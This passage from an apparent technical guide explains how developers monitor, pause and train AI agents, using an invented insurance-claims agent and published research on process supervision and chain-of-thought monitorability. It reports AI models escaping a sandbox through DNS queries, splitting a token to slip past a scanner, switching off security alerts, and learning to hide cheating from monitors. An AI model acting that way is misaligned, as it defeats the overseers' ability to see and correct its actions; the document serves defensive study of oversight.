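The replay also can't show how soon somebody would have acted on the alert. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every kind of work. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work page people during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. An evaluation like the one in July seems to fall under the working-hours rule. If those hours ran from nine to five on weekdays, an alert at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours,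 about twice the warning time in the replay. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

A real escape in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, which computers normally send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. These times again come from OpenAI. They also cover only one escape, which the monitors caught, and any escape the monitors missed would have no detection time.

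METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system as it was up to 21 July. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary in October, according to CNA.

### Holding the agent or reviewing its work later

The insurer's check after step 15 is a blocking check, because the agent waits for the verdict. Most of OpenAI's reviews run while the agent keeps working. A designer can choose among the following arrangements.

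| Arrangement | What the agent does during the check | What the check can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | Waits | The action under review | Delay at every check, and good work held up by false alarms |
| Live monitor that can pause the session | Keeps working | Whatever the agent would have done after the pause | Any harm before the pause |
| Review after the session | Has already finished | Similar harm in later sessions | Any harm during the session |

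OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its coding agents belongs in the last row. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as of March. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read the tool calls and internal reasoning after each session ended, and passed suspicious cases to people.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on an analysis of such arrangements by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. They applied methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer, pieced together from public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrived about 30 minutes later. By then, a colleague might already have approved the agent's code and merged it into the shared codebase,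 so the monitor could not be relied on to stop a bad change despite its wide coverage. The delay matters more when a developer introduces a new model, because the monitor applies rules written for the old one until somebody updates them.

In July, OpenAI described a monitor that could act during a session. Its long-running model had tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole string. The model described this plan in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A check on each action alone could have accepted the fragments, but the plan was visible to a monitor that read the reasoning.

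OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may look into the alarm and then let the work continue.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by rerunning the model in a small number of environments where it had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too lenient in one case, where the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. In a live system, the insurer should grade such a miss by the damage the action could have done.

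A blocking check would have held that command until somebody had read it. But blocking every call can add long delays. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls in a session and each check takes ten seconds. Holding every call adds 33 minutes. If only ten of the calls can change anything outside the sandbox, holding just those adds less than two minutes. The checks also use computation. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, cite Anthropic's finding that real-time classifiers for policy violations can raise the cost of running a model by more than 20%. They also give an example of the harm that late detection can cause. In March, an agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it.

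OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that safeguards which block actions also limit what the company can learn about how a model would behave without them. If the insurer's software stops an agent at the first sign of a wrong account number, the insurer never finds out whether the agent would have corrected it.

Delayed review is safest inside a sandbox, where the developer can discard whatever the agent has done. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training than later, when the models have wider access. During training, delay also avoids giving the model a reason to hide misconduct from its monitors. But the September escape shows that once an agent gets out of the sandbox, its actions can become irreversible before the next review.

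The insurer needs some delayed review as well as its blocking check on payments. An agent that resolves every doubtful case in favour of one repair firm may pass that check each time, and only a review of many finished traces is likely to reveal the pattern.

### Choosing a response to a failed check

After a failed check, the software can roll back the work, pause or stop the run, ask a person, or let the agent retry. The right choice depends on whether the problem looks like an ordinary error and on how much harm the agent could do next.

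| Response | When it fits | In the insurance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A local error, probably due to chance, with no effect outside the trace | At step 13, the agent subtracts the excess twice |
| Roll back | An early error on which later steps depend | The verdict on step 7 arrives after step 10 and rejects the stated cause |
| Pause | A missing verdict or a suspicion, when continuing could do harm | The payment order is ready, but the check on exclusions hasn't finished |
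| Ask a person | A question of judgement or authority | The policy's wording leaves it unclear whether the damage counts as gradual deterioration |
| Stop | Strong evidence that the agent has crossed a boundary or is interfering with its controls | The agent tries to change the payment order after the check has approved it |

Letting an agent retry after an alarm about misconduct is dangerous. If a monitor catches 80% of attempts and the agent tries again after each alarm, it has a 67% chance of getting through within five attempts. Its chance may be even higher, because it can learn from a refusal what the checker is looking for. OpenAI's long-running model disguised the token only after the scanner had blocked it. Suspected misconduct should therefore at least trigger a pause, even if the same software lets the agent retry calculations.

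Rollback has to cover everything the agent changed, not just the text of its trace. If the insurance agent wrote "burst pipe" into the notes file before the check rejected that cause, the software has to restore the file too. Otherwise the agent may read the entry on its next attempt and repeat the mistake.

Someone needs the authority to end a pause. In the July system, that person is the user, who usually knows enough about the task to recognise a false alarm. But the user also wants the work finished, so for a possible security breach, the insurer should give the decision to someone who isn't waiting for the result.

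The insurer can't expect its AI supplier to make that decision. OpenAI runs an adapted version of its monitoring for outside customers who use tools with its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user why. Business customers can have alerts sent automatically to their security teams. Diario TI reports that the monitoring covers tool requests made through OpenAI's Responses interface but not through the older Chat Completions interface. If OpenAI has agreed to retain no data, the monitor may also have less context.

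A pause also has to reach every agent involved. The agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated through an improvised message board, so halting one might have left the others running. Stopping a run also requires further work. Those agents had obtained credentials, and a copied credential stays valid after the agent stops. Responders have to revoke it and look for programs the agent left running, and they should save the trace before anyone cleans up.

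The agent must not be able to switch off the alarm. OpenAI describes an agent that a user had told not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and switched off security alerts. Nothing in the account suggests that it wanted to hide anything. If the insurance agent can edit the settings of its own checks, it could also remove them through a misunderstanding.

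Sometimes the right response goes beyond the run that raised the alarm. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune. The company also tracks the rate of misalignment flags during a training run to help decide whether to continue, change or pause it. In the insurer's system, a single flag may justify holding one payment, while ten flags of the same kind in a week would justify suspending the agent while someone looks for a common cause.

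Somebody must have the authority to give that order. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found no person or team named in developers' public safety frameworks as having the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. They did find a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw it. The study used only public documents, so the companies may well have assigned these duties internally. An insurer can avoid this uncertainty by writing down who may pause the agent, who may restart it and who covers for each of them at night.

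### Approval requests and tired reviewers

Each extra request for a person's approval leaves less time for the others, so asking a person at every alarm may not be the safest response. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of security operations centre staff report burnout. The comparison makes the problem plausible, but these figures are about alerts, not requests for approval, and burnout doesn't measure how many dangerous cases a tired person lets through, so they don't give the insurer an error rate to plan with.

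The insurer's payment check shows how requests build up. In the previous section's figures, one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and the check flags 80% of wrong payments and 5% of good ones. At 1,000 claims a day, a reviewer would receive about 51 requests a day, and on average fewer than one would concern a wrong payment. One person working eight hours would have about nine minutes for each request.

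Suppose, using invented rates, that a reviewer with enough time approves 5% of the wrong payments and a rushed one approves 40%. Together with the check, the careful reviewer stops 76% of wrong payments and the rushed reviewer only 48%. Suppose the insurer then makes the check less sensitive, so that it flags 70% of wrong payments and 1% of good ones. The reviewer now gets about 11 requests a day and can spend 45 minutes on each. If that is enough time to be careful again, the check and the reviewer together stop 66.5% of wrong payments, which is more than the rushed reviewer stopped with the more sensitive check.

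To find its own rates, the insurer can add test requests containing known errors to the queue, using dummy claims that can't trigger a payment. It should compare the share that reviewers approve on quiet and busy days, and early and late in a shift. With 100 test requests in each condition, it could reliably tell an error rate of 5% from one of 20%. Frequent tests would probably make reviewers more alert, since they would see errors more often than in real work, so the true rates may be higher than the measured ones.

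Overload can also weaken the checks. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe how exceptions to permissions accumulate, how organisations remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real, and how review requirements stay the same while the amount of code to review grows. Each decision can seem sensible at the time. They caution that one of their methods assumes people are doing their best under pressure, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls.

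A rule that has never caught anything may still be worth keeping. If it finds no misconduct in 1,000 claims, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, even if the rule never misses a case. If such a rule raises too many false alarms, the insurer can collect its alerts for a weekly review instead of interrupting people with each one. But a rule that guards an irreversible payment should still be able to hold the payment, so the insurer has to make that rule more precise or hire another reviewer.

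## Using step-level checks in training

In a working system, the verdict on a step determines what happens to one piece of work. Developers can also use these verdicts to train the model to write better steps, which is called process supervision. The more common method, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the insurance agent arrived at the right payment.

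A checker's errors do more damage in training than in live use. A checker that scores confident prose too highly will sometimes pass a bad step in live use, but a model trained on its scores will learn to write confident prose.

### From labelled steps to a changed model

Process supervision usually goes through these stages.

1. People or programs divide many solutions into steps and label each step right or wrong. They often stop at the first wrong step, because it is unclear how to judge later steps that build on it.
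2. The developer trains a process reward model on these labels, so that it can score each step of a new solution between 0 and 1.
3. Software can use the scores to rank finished solutions. It combines the scores of each solution, by multiplying them or taking the lowest, and returns the best solution. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 multiply to 0.73, while 0.99, 0.99 and 0.6 multiply to 0.59, so one doubtful step outweighs two excellent ones.
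4. The developer can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Ranking only chooses among solutions that the model already produces, while reinforcement learning changes what it produces. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out a widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt *i* gets a reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>. Its advantage is

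*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the insurance agent settles a claim four times and gets the right amount once. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If the successful attempt contained a harmless mistake, the update reinforces that too. Step scores let the developer treat the mistake differently from the steps around it.

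### Estimating a step's value by finishing the solution

Human labels are expensive, so developers often let a model produce them. They stop a solution after a step, have the model finish it *n* times, and calculate

value of the step = (continuations that reach the right answer)/*n*

These continuations are called rollouts. In the following invented example, the developer knows from a settled claim that the right payment is €7,700.

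| What the agent writes at step 11 | Is the step right? | Rollouts that reach €7,700 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces the furniture from €2,400 to €2,000 | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Misreads the furniture's value as €2,600 and reduces it to €2,000 | No | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Leaves the furniture at €2,400 | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

The misreading scores as high as the correct step because the policy's limit brings both values down to €2,000. Leaving the furniture at €2,400 still gets some credit because the agent sometimes notices the limit later. A correct step can also score zero if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

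Some developers label a step good if any rollout succeeds, which would pass all three versions of step 11. Under this rule, more sampling makes the labels worse. A mistake that the model recovers from 10% of the time has a 57% chance of passing with 8 rollouts and a 97% chance with 32. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that a model may reach the right answer from a wrong step. A rollout value measures how often the model reaches the right answer from a step, which is useful for search but doesn't show whether the step is valid.

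Fan and colleagues compare many checkers on ProcessBench, where a checker must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Of two checkers built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one trained on rollout labels scored 28.9 out of 100 and the one trained on human labels scored 56.5. Their training sets also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

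### What the early experiments found

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on a natural-language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either the final answers or human judgements of the steps. Outcome feedback alone led to about the same rate of wrong final answers as process feedback and needed fewer labels. But correct steps required process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Their best results reduced wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

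A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used harder problems, from the MATH dataset. Human labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. To get more out of each label, the researchers mostly showed them convincing solutions with wrong answers. Reward models then chose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for a majority vote.

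The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran smaller, controlled comparisons, which again favoured process supervision. However, they used the scores only to rank solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their result shows that step labels help select right answers, but Uesato and colleagues' result is better evidence that process feedback makes the steps themselves more valid.

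### Using step scores only when the answer gives no signal

A model learns nothing from outcome rewards on a problem if all its attempts fail, because every advantage is then zero. A model with a 5% chance of success fails all eight of its attempts 66% of the time. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training, and still on 39.9% after one full pass through the data.

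VeriGate uses a process reward model only for such groups. If some attempts are right and others wrong, the software trains on the final answers as usual. If all are wrong, it gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that attempt:

*c*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> = *r*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> + *r*<sub>*i*,*j*+1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*i*,*S*</sub>

Here *r*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> is the score of step *j* in attempt *i*, and *S* is the last step of that attempt. The software then subtracts the mean of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation. A step gets more credit if good steps follow it.

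The method modestly raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, from 24.8% to 27.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but these figures average the relative gains on each benchmark. Most of the 12% comes from AIME, where the larger model's accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, or one more problem out of 30.

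Limiting when step scores are used matters more than having them. Agrawal and colleagues multiplied the step scores for each attempt into a single reward. When they used this reward instead of the answer check on every problem, the smaller model's average fell to 10.0%. When they used it only on problems where all attempts had failed, the average was 26.7%.

The evidence on step validity is weaker because it comes from another reward model. On hard problems, solutions from a model trained directly on the multiplied scores got 0.51 from the reward model used in training but 0.03 from a different one. VeriGate's solutions got 0.20 from the first and 0.14 from the second. They were evidently less fitted to the reward model used in training, but neither score shows that the steps were correct.

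Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a model can't gain by shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group equally. The proof doesn't cover changes that affect the sums unequally. If a phrase adds 0.1 to every step's score, the sums grow most where many steps follow, so longer solutions can still gain from it.

### Rewarding claims that a program can check

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the model's claims against ground truth instead of using learned scores. Their main test is chess, where a strong engine can evaluate every position. They first train the model on 10,000 example traces that name candidate moves, predict how play will continue and state a chance of winning for each. A program can find these claims by their place in the text. During reinforcement learning, they reward the model for correct format, move quality and accurate claims.

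The total for claims is a weighted sum, with more weight on the types of claim the model scores poorly on. If *μ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the model's recent average score on claims of type *k*, the weight for that type is proportional to exp((1 − *μ*<sub>*k*</sub>)/*T*), subject to a minimum. A lower *T* concentrates more of the reward on the types the model still gets wrong.

| Training | Chess: best move found | Chess: move agrees with stated chances | Maths: right answer | Maths: correct arithmetic claims |
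|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example traces only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 44.6% | 63.8% |
| Plus reward for the result | 53.4% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Plus reward for the claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 76.3% | 90.5% |

The chess figures are for Qwen3-8B and the mathematics figures are for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K. Rewarding the claims improves step validity and leaves the answers about the same. Outcome rewards alone did far more damage with another 8-billion-parameter model, and nearly 70% of that model's moves contradicted the chances it had stated.

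This result bears on Elimelech and colleagues' proposal to train models to state checkable claims. Kim and colleagues fix which claims the model must make, so it has fewer chances to earn rewards for trivial ones. But because accuracy did not change, it is unclear whether the model uses its claims to choose a move. The claims may accurately annotate a choice that the network makes in some other way, and only intervening on the reasoning could rule that out.

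### Planting errors at a known step

A developer can also get reliable labels by introducing errors deliberately. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of logical inferences that a symbolic prover has verified. They alter one step in a way that suits its form, such as reversing a rule, and confirm that the altered step is invalid. The prover then recalculates all later steps as if the false conclusion were true, and they translate the original and altered chains into ordinary language.

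In the insurance claim, the developer could plant an error by removing the furniture limit at step 11 and recalculating the later steps, ending at €8,100. Each later step would follow from the one before, so a reward model couldn't find the error just by looking for a contradiction in those steps. The developer would know exactly where the reasoning first went wrong, which can't be established from rollouts.

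Chi and Wang used the trained reward model to choose among eight solutions to logic problems. Compared with selection by the untrained base model, the average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 with Qwen-2.5-7B. The best alternative reward models scored only slightly lower, at 0.575 and 0.610. The gains came from better selection, since Chi and Wang did not train the solving model to write more valid steps. On ProcessBench's mathematics problems, training on 20,000 examples raised Llama's score from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still very low.

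Their data also show that a checker's average accuracy across steps can overstate how well it finds the first error. On 100 traces of seven to ten steps, GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly but identified the first wrong step in only 57.5% of traces. The second figure is the relevant one for a system that rolls back to the first error.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, trains a checker without step labels. The checker reads a finished solution, writes out its own reasoning, labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward only if that prediction is correct. The idea is that a checker that examines the steps carefully will predict the outcome better, so rewarding correct predictions will also reinforce careful examination.

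They support this with a bound on how much the checker's written reasoning, *Z*, must reveal about the true step labels, *Y*. Let *D* be the true outcome, *R* the network's internal state after it has read the solution but before it writes, and *P*<sub>e</sub> the rate of wrong predictions. Then

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*<sub>b</sub>(*P*<sub>e</sub>) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *H*<sub>b</sub>(*P*<sub>e</sub>) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *P*<sub>e</sub>. Suppose half the solutions are wrong, and the network has no information about which ones before it writes. If the checker predicts 10% of outcomes wrongly and the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1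 = 0.43 bits about the step labels.

This bound doesn't explain why the checker would learn to locate errors. A checker that wrote only "there is a mistake somewhere" could satisfy it, because that statement gives some information about the labels. The evidence that TIPS works is therefore experimental. After training on 3,200 solutions labelled only right or wrong, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2, the highest score of any trained reward model in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters.

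The gains were much smaller for agents using tools, where the same model's accuracy at finding the first wrong response rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues expect weaker results where step labels don't determine success, as with agents, which can recover from a bad tool call or fail despite a series of sensible ones. TIPS improves the detection of invalid steps but doesn't by itself change the model that writes them.

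### Grading correctness and grading intentions

All these methods grade whether reasoning is correct. A developer could also grade what the reasoning reveals about the model's intentions, by running a monitor during training and penalising any sign of misconduct it finds. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) tested this on agents that cheated on their tasks. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but after too much of it they still cheated at a significant rate and wrote chains of thought that hid their intent.

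An invented example suggests why. The insurance agent earns 1 point for closing a claim and loses 1 if a monitor finds an improper motive in its reasoning. Honest work closes 60% of claims, for an average reward of 0.6. An agent that closes a claim by entering a false cause gets 0 if it writes down its motive and 1 if it doesn't. At first the agent may not have tried cheating silently, so the penalty pushes it towards honest work. Once it happens to cheat without writing down the motive, training favours silent cheating over honest work.

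A penalty for a wrong sum works differently because the monitor can check the sum against the documents. The agent can avoid the penalty by calculating correctly, and if a form requires the figure, leaving it out counts as a failure. Rewarding correct steps can therefore make reasoning easier to check. No document shows the agent's intention, so the monitor can penalise a bad intention only when the agent states it. The agent can easily avoid that penalty by leaving the intention unstated, so punishing these statements can remove evidence that the monitor needs.

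If the insurer trained its own agent, it could apply this by rewarding accurate dates, limits and totals in the forms the agent already fills in, and by keeping the output of the monitor that reads the reasoning at step 7 out of the reward. The separation is imperfect because a learned reward model may favour a style as well as correctness, and rewards for correct prose may teach the agent to leave out guesses and doubts. Kim and colleagues graded claims inside the chain of thought, but did not test whether a model trained this way still reveals an improper motive.

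Grading only a model's output can still affect its reasoning, although OpenAI expects reasoning to stay candid if nobody grades it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this happens. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe output more likely, so the reward for the output reinforces that reasoning. The paper reports countermeasures that gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

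Outcome rewards can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that the improvements reported early in training depend strongly on the training data, particularly on its diversity and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning harms monitorability. Developers therefore have to measure the effect in each training run.

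A related danger is that the reward doesn't match what the developer wanted. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes training the model to state what it is being rewarded for. The developer first infers a description of the rewarded behaviour from the model's attempts, and tests whether giving this description to an untrained model raises its reward. In a new training run, the developer generates attempts with the description in the prompt but trains the model on them without it, so that the model learns to mention the objective unprompted. If the insurer's reward had accidentally favoured closing cases quickly, the agent might write that this was its aim. This method rewards disclosure instead of punishing it, but a wrong description could teach the model to state a wrong reason.

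### When OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

Developers can reward or penalize a model's reasoning without meaning to. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines such a case at OpenAI. OpenAI uses language models as graders, which read transcripts and produce scores that contribute to the reward. During part of the training of several recent models, the graders could see the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

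OpenAI concluded that exposing the models' reasoning to graders during training was unlikely to have harmed monitorability much. It found no measurable difference between the rewards from graders that could see the reasoning and those from graders that couldn't. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect, but it didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had.

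The Redwood reviewer mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for the tests to detect. For example, a model might mention a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader might lower the reward only in those. That is about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives ten times as many, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its general monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that training suppressed something of this kind.

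Small effects are harder to dismiss at the scale of modern training. Graders that can't see the reasoning may disagree with each other in about 3% of cases because their prompts differ slightly, so a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed. If the run used ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, a 1% effect on 1.5% of the attempts would still involve 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's experiments are good evidence about the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but weaker evidence about rare admissions, which training might remove at a different speed.

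Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI. According to Redwood Research, it accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes. The reviewer also warns against focusing only on such exposure, because training on the outputs of earlier models and the indirect effects of output rewards may harm monitorability more. Automatically recording what each grader receives is still an easy precaution, and it would have revealed both mistakes during training.

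### Training for monitorability without a monitor

A developer who wants more informative reasoning doesn't have to put a monitor in the reward. Bakker and Anwar reward reasoning that helps to predict the model's output, without asking whether the output is good or what the reasoning admits. The model makes *n* attempts at a prompt *x*, each with a chain of thought *z* and an output *o*. The reward for attempt *i* is

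*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/|*o*<sub>*i*</sub>|) [log *p*(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>*i*</sub>) − log((1/*n*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>*k*</sub>))]

where |*o*<sub>*i*</sub>| is the length of the output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all the attempts. Suppose the insurance agent makes four attempts. If "pay €7,700" has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward, before dividing by length, is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 in all four cases, the reward is zero, because it made no difference which reasoning the agent had written.

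The software also caps the rewards within each group of attempts so that the most informative quarter earns nothing extra, which focuses the training on improving the least informative reasoning. In addition, it penalises the model for changing what it outputs after a given chain of thought. Without that penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

Bakker and Anwar first damaged the reasoning of three models in different ways and then tried to repair it.

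| Cause of the damage | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for short reasoning | Judged monitorability on GPQA-Diamond down from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | 56% of the loss recovered, with 80% of the saving in tokens kept |
| Training to evade a monitor on coding tasks | Monitor catches 1.4% of cheating | Monitor catches 37.4% of cheating |
| Training on documents about a monitor and the threat of shutdown | Monitor catches 39.5% of deceptive answers | Monitor catches 93.1% of deceptive answers |

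The repair also changed behaviour. Cheating on the coding tasks fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of solutions that worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. In the third test, where a customer-service model had learned to deny product defects, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, still above the original model's rate of less than 1%. Bakker and Anwar distinguish revelation, where the model behaves as before but what it is doing becomes visible in its reasoning, from replacement, where both its reasoning and its behaviour change. On the coding tasks, most of the gain in working solutions came from replacement.

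They also trained an undamaged 7-billion-parameter model on three safety benchmarks. Two monitors and an activation probe became better at predicting whether its answer would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe answers and on unsafe answers, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. This is probably the most encouraging result for a developer whose model has no known damage.

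The repairs were incomplete, though. After the coding repair, the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating. On two other sets of questions, the repair after compression recovered only 42% and 24% of the loss, although the abstract claims it recovers most or all. There is also little evidence that the reasoning came to influence answers more. On GPQA, the share of the undamaged model's traces with at least one influential passage went from 41.9% to 45.5%, a rise well within the margin of error, while the traces became about 60% longer.

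Predicting the output is also a weaker aim than explaining it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that monitoring can work only if the reasoning carries some information about the output, but that this isn't enough. An agent could earn the reward by announcing "I will pay €7,700" without giving its reason. If all its attempts at a claim end in the same payment, the reward is close to zero however openly the agent reasons.

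*Learning to Be Monitored* takes the opposite approach by putting a fixed monitor in the reward, alongside a check on the outcome. It then tests the model with three different monitors, which guards against mistaking a habit that scores well with one monitor for a general improvement. Bakker and Anwar's method gives the model no particular monitor to evade, but they haven't tested whether its gains survive later training or renewed pressure to hide misconduct. A developer who uses either method therefore needs to measure monitorability again after the last stage of training, with monitors that weren't used in training.

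## Keeping a record that people can audit

However a developer trains a model, someone may have to judge one of its decisions long after the run has ended. Eight months after the insurer paid €7,700, the policyholder complains that €2,000 for the furniture was too little. The auditor who handles the complaint didn't see the agent work, so to reconstruct the decision she has to find out which documents the agent had, which rule it applied to them, and which version of the model and its instructions produced the result. To contest the decision, the policyholder needs a specific finding to dispute, such as "the furniture limit in section 6 applies", and the wording and evidence behind it, so a letter that contains only the final amount isn't enough.

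### The record of one checkpoint

The record can conveniently have one entry per checkpoint, because a checker has reached a verdict there on a specific statement. The invented entry below covers the insurer's check after step 9, in a version of the insurance claim where the plumber's report mentions a corroded joint.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Claim 4471, after step 9, 22 April, 10:14 |
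| Agent | Model and version, version 12 of the insurer's instructions |
| Text seen | Raw trace of steps 7 to 9 |
| Evidence seen | Section 4 of the policy and the plumber's report, each with its fingerprint |
| Evidence missing | No photograph of the pipe on file |
| Claim tested | "No exclusion in section 4 applies", with one finding for each exclusion |
| Checker | Review model, version 3, prompt version 8, with its measured miss and false-alarm rates |
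| Verdict | Eleven exclusions passed; "unknown" for gradual deterioration, because of the corroded joint |
| Response | The agent continued to step 15, where the software held the payment |
| Human override | A named claims handler changed "unknown" to "does not apply" at 14:40, after the plumber confirmed by telephone that the pipe had split away from the joint; note of the call attached |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different string, so the auditor can confirm that the archived policy is the one the checker read. The entry also shows that this checker never saw steps 1 to 6, so its verdict is no evidence that the agent got the dates right.

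The software should add an override to the record without deleting the original verdict. Otherwise nobody could count how often people overrule the checker, or notice if one handler always does.

The version numbers matter because the insurer has to run the same agent again to test whether the furniture limit affected the payment. Suppliers withdraw old models, so a rerun may be impossible eight months later. The insurer can run such tests on a sample of claims soon after closing them and store the results with the records.

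### Why passed checks don't explain a decision

If all five of the insurer's checks pass, the auditor knows that the dates fit, the stated cause matches the report, no exclusion clearly applies, the sum is right and the account is on file. The checks don't show her why the agent settled the doubtful points as it did, because a check passes any finding that is good enough.

Two policyholders' plumbers might both mention corrosion, yet the agent might treat one case as a burst pipe and the other as gradual deterioration. A reasonable checker could accept either finding. The difference may be due to the tone of a letter, which may not appear in the agent's reasoning, as the thyroid experiments showed for a patient's sex. An auditor who reads either record by itself will find nothing wrong. She has to compare many claims with similar reports, which is practical only if every record uses the same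 fields for the cause, the exclusions and the verdict. If she finds a pattern, she can test the explanation by rerunning some of the claims with a neutral letter.

### Whether people can follow the reasoning

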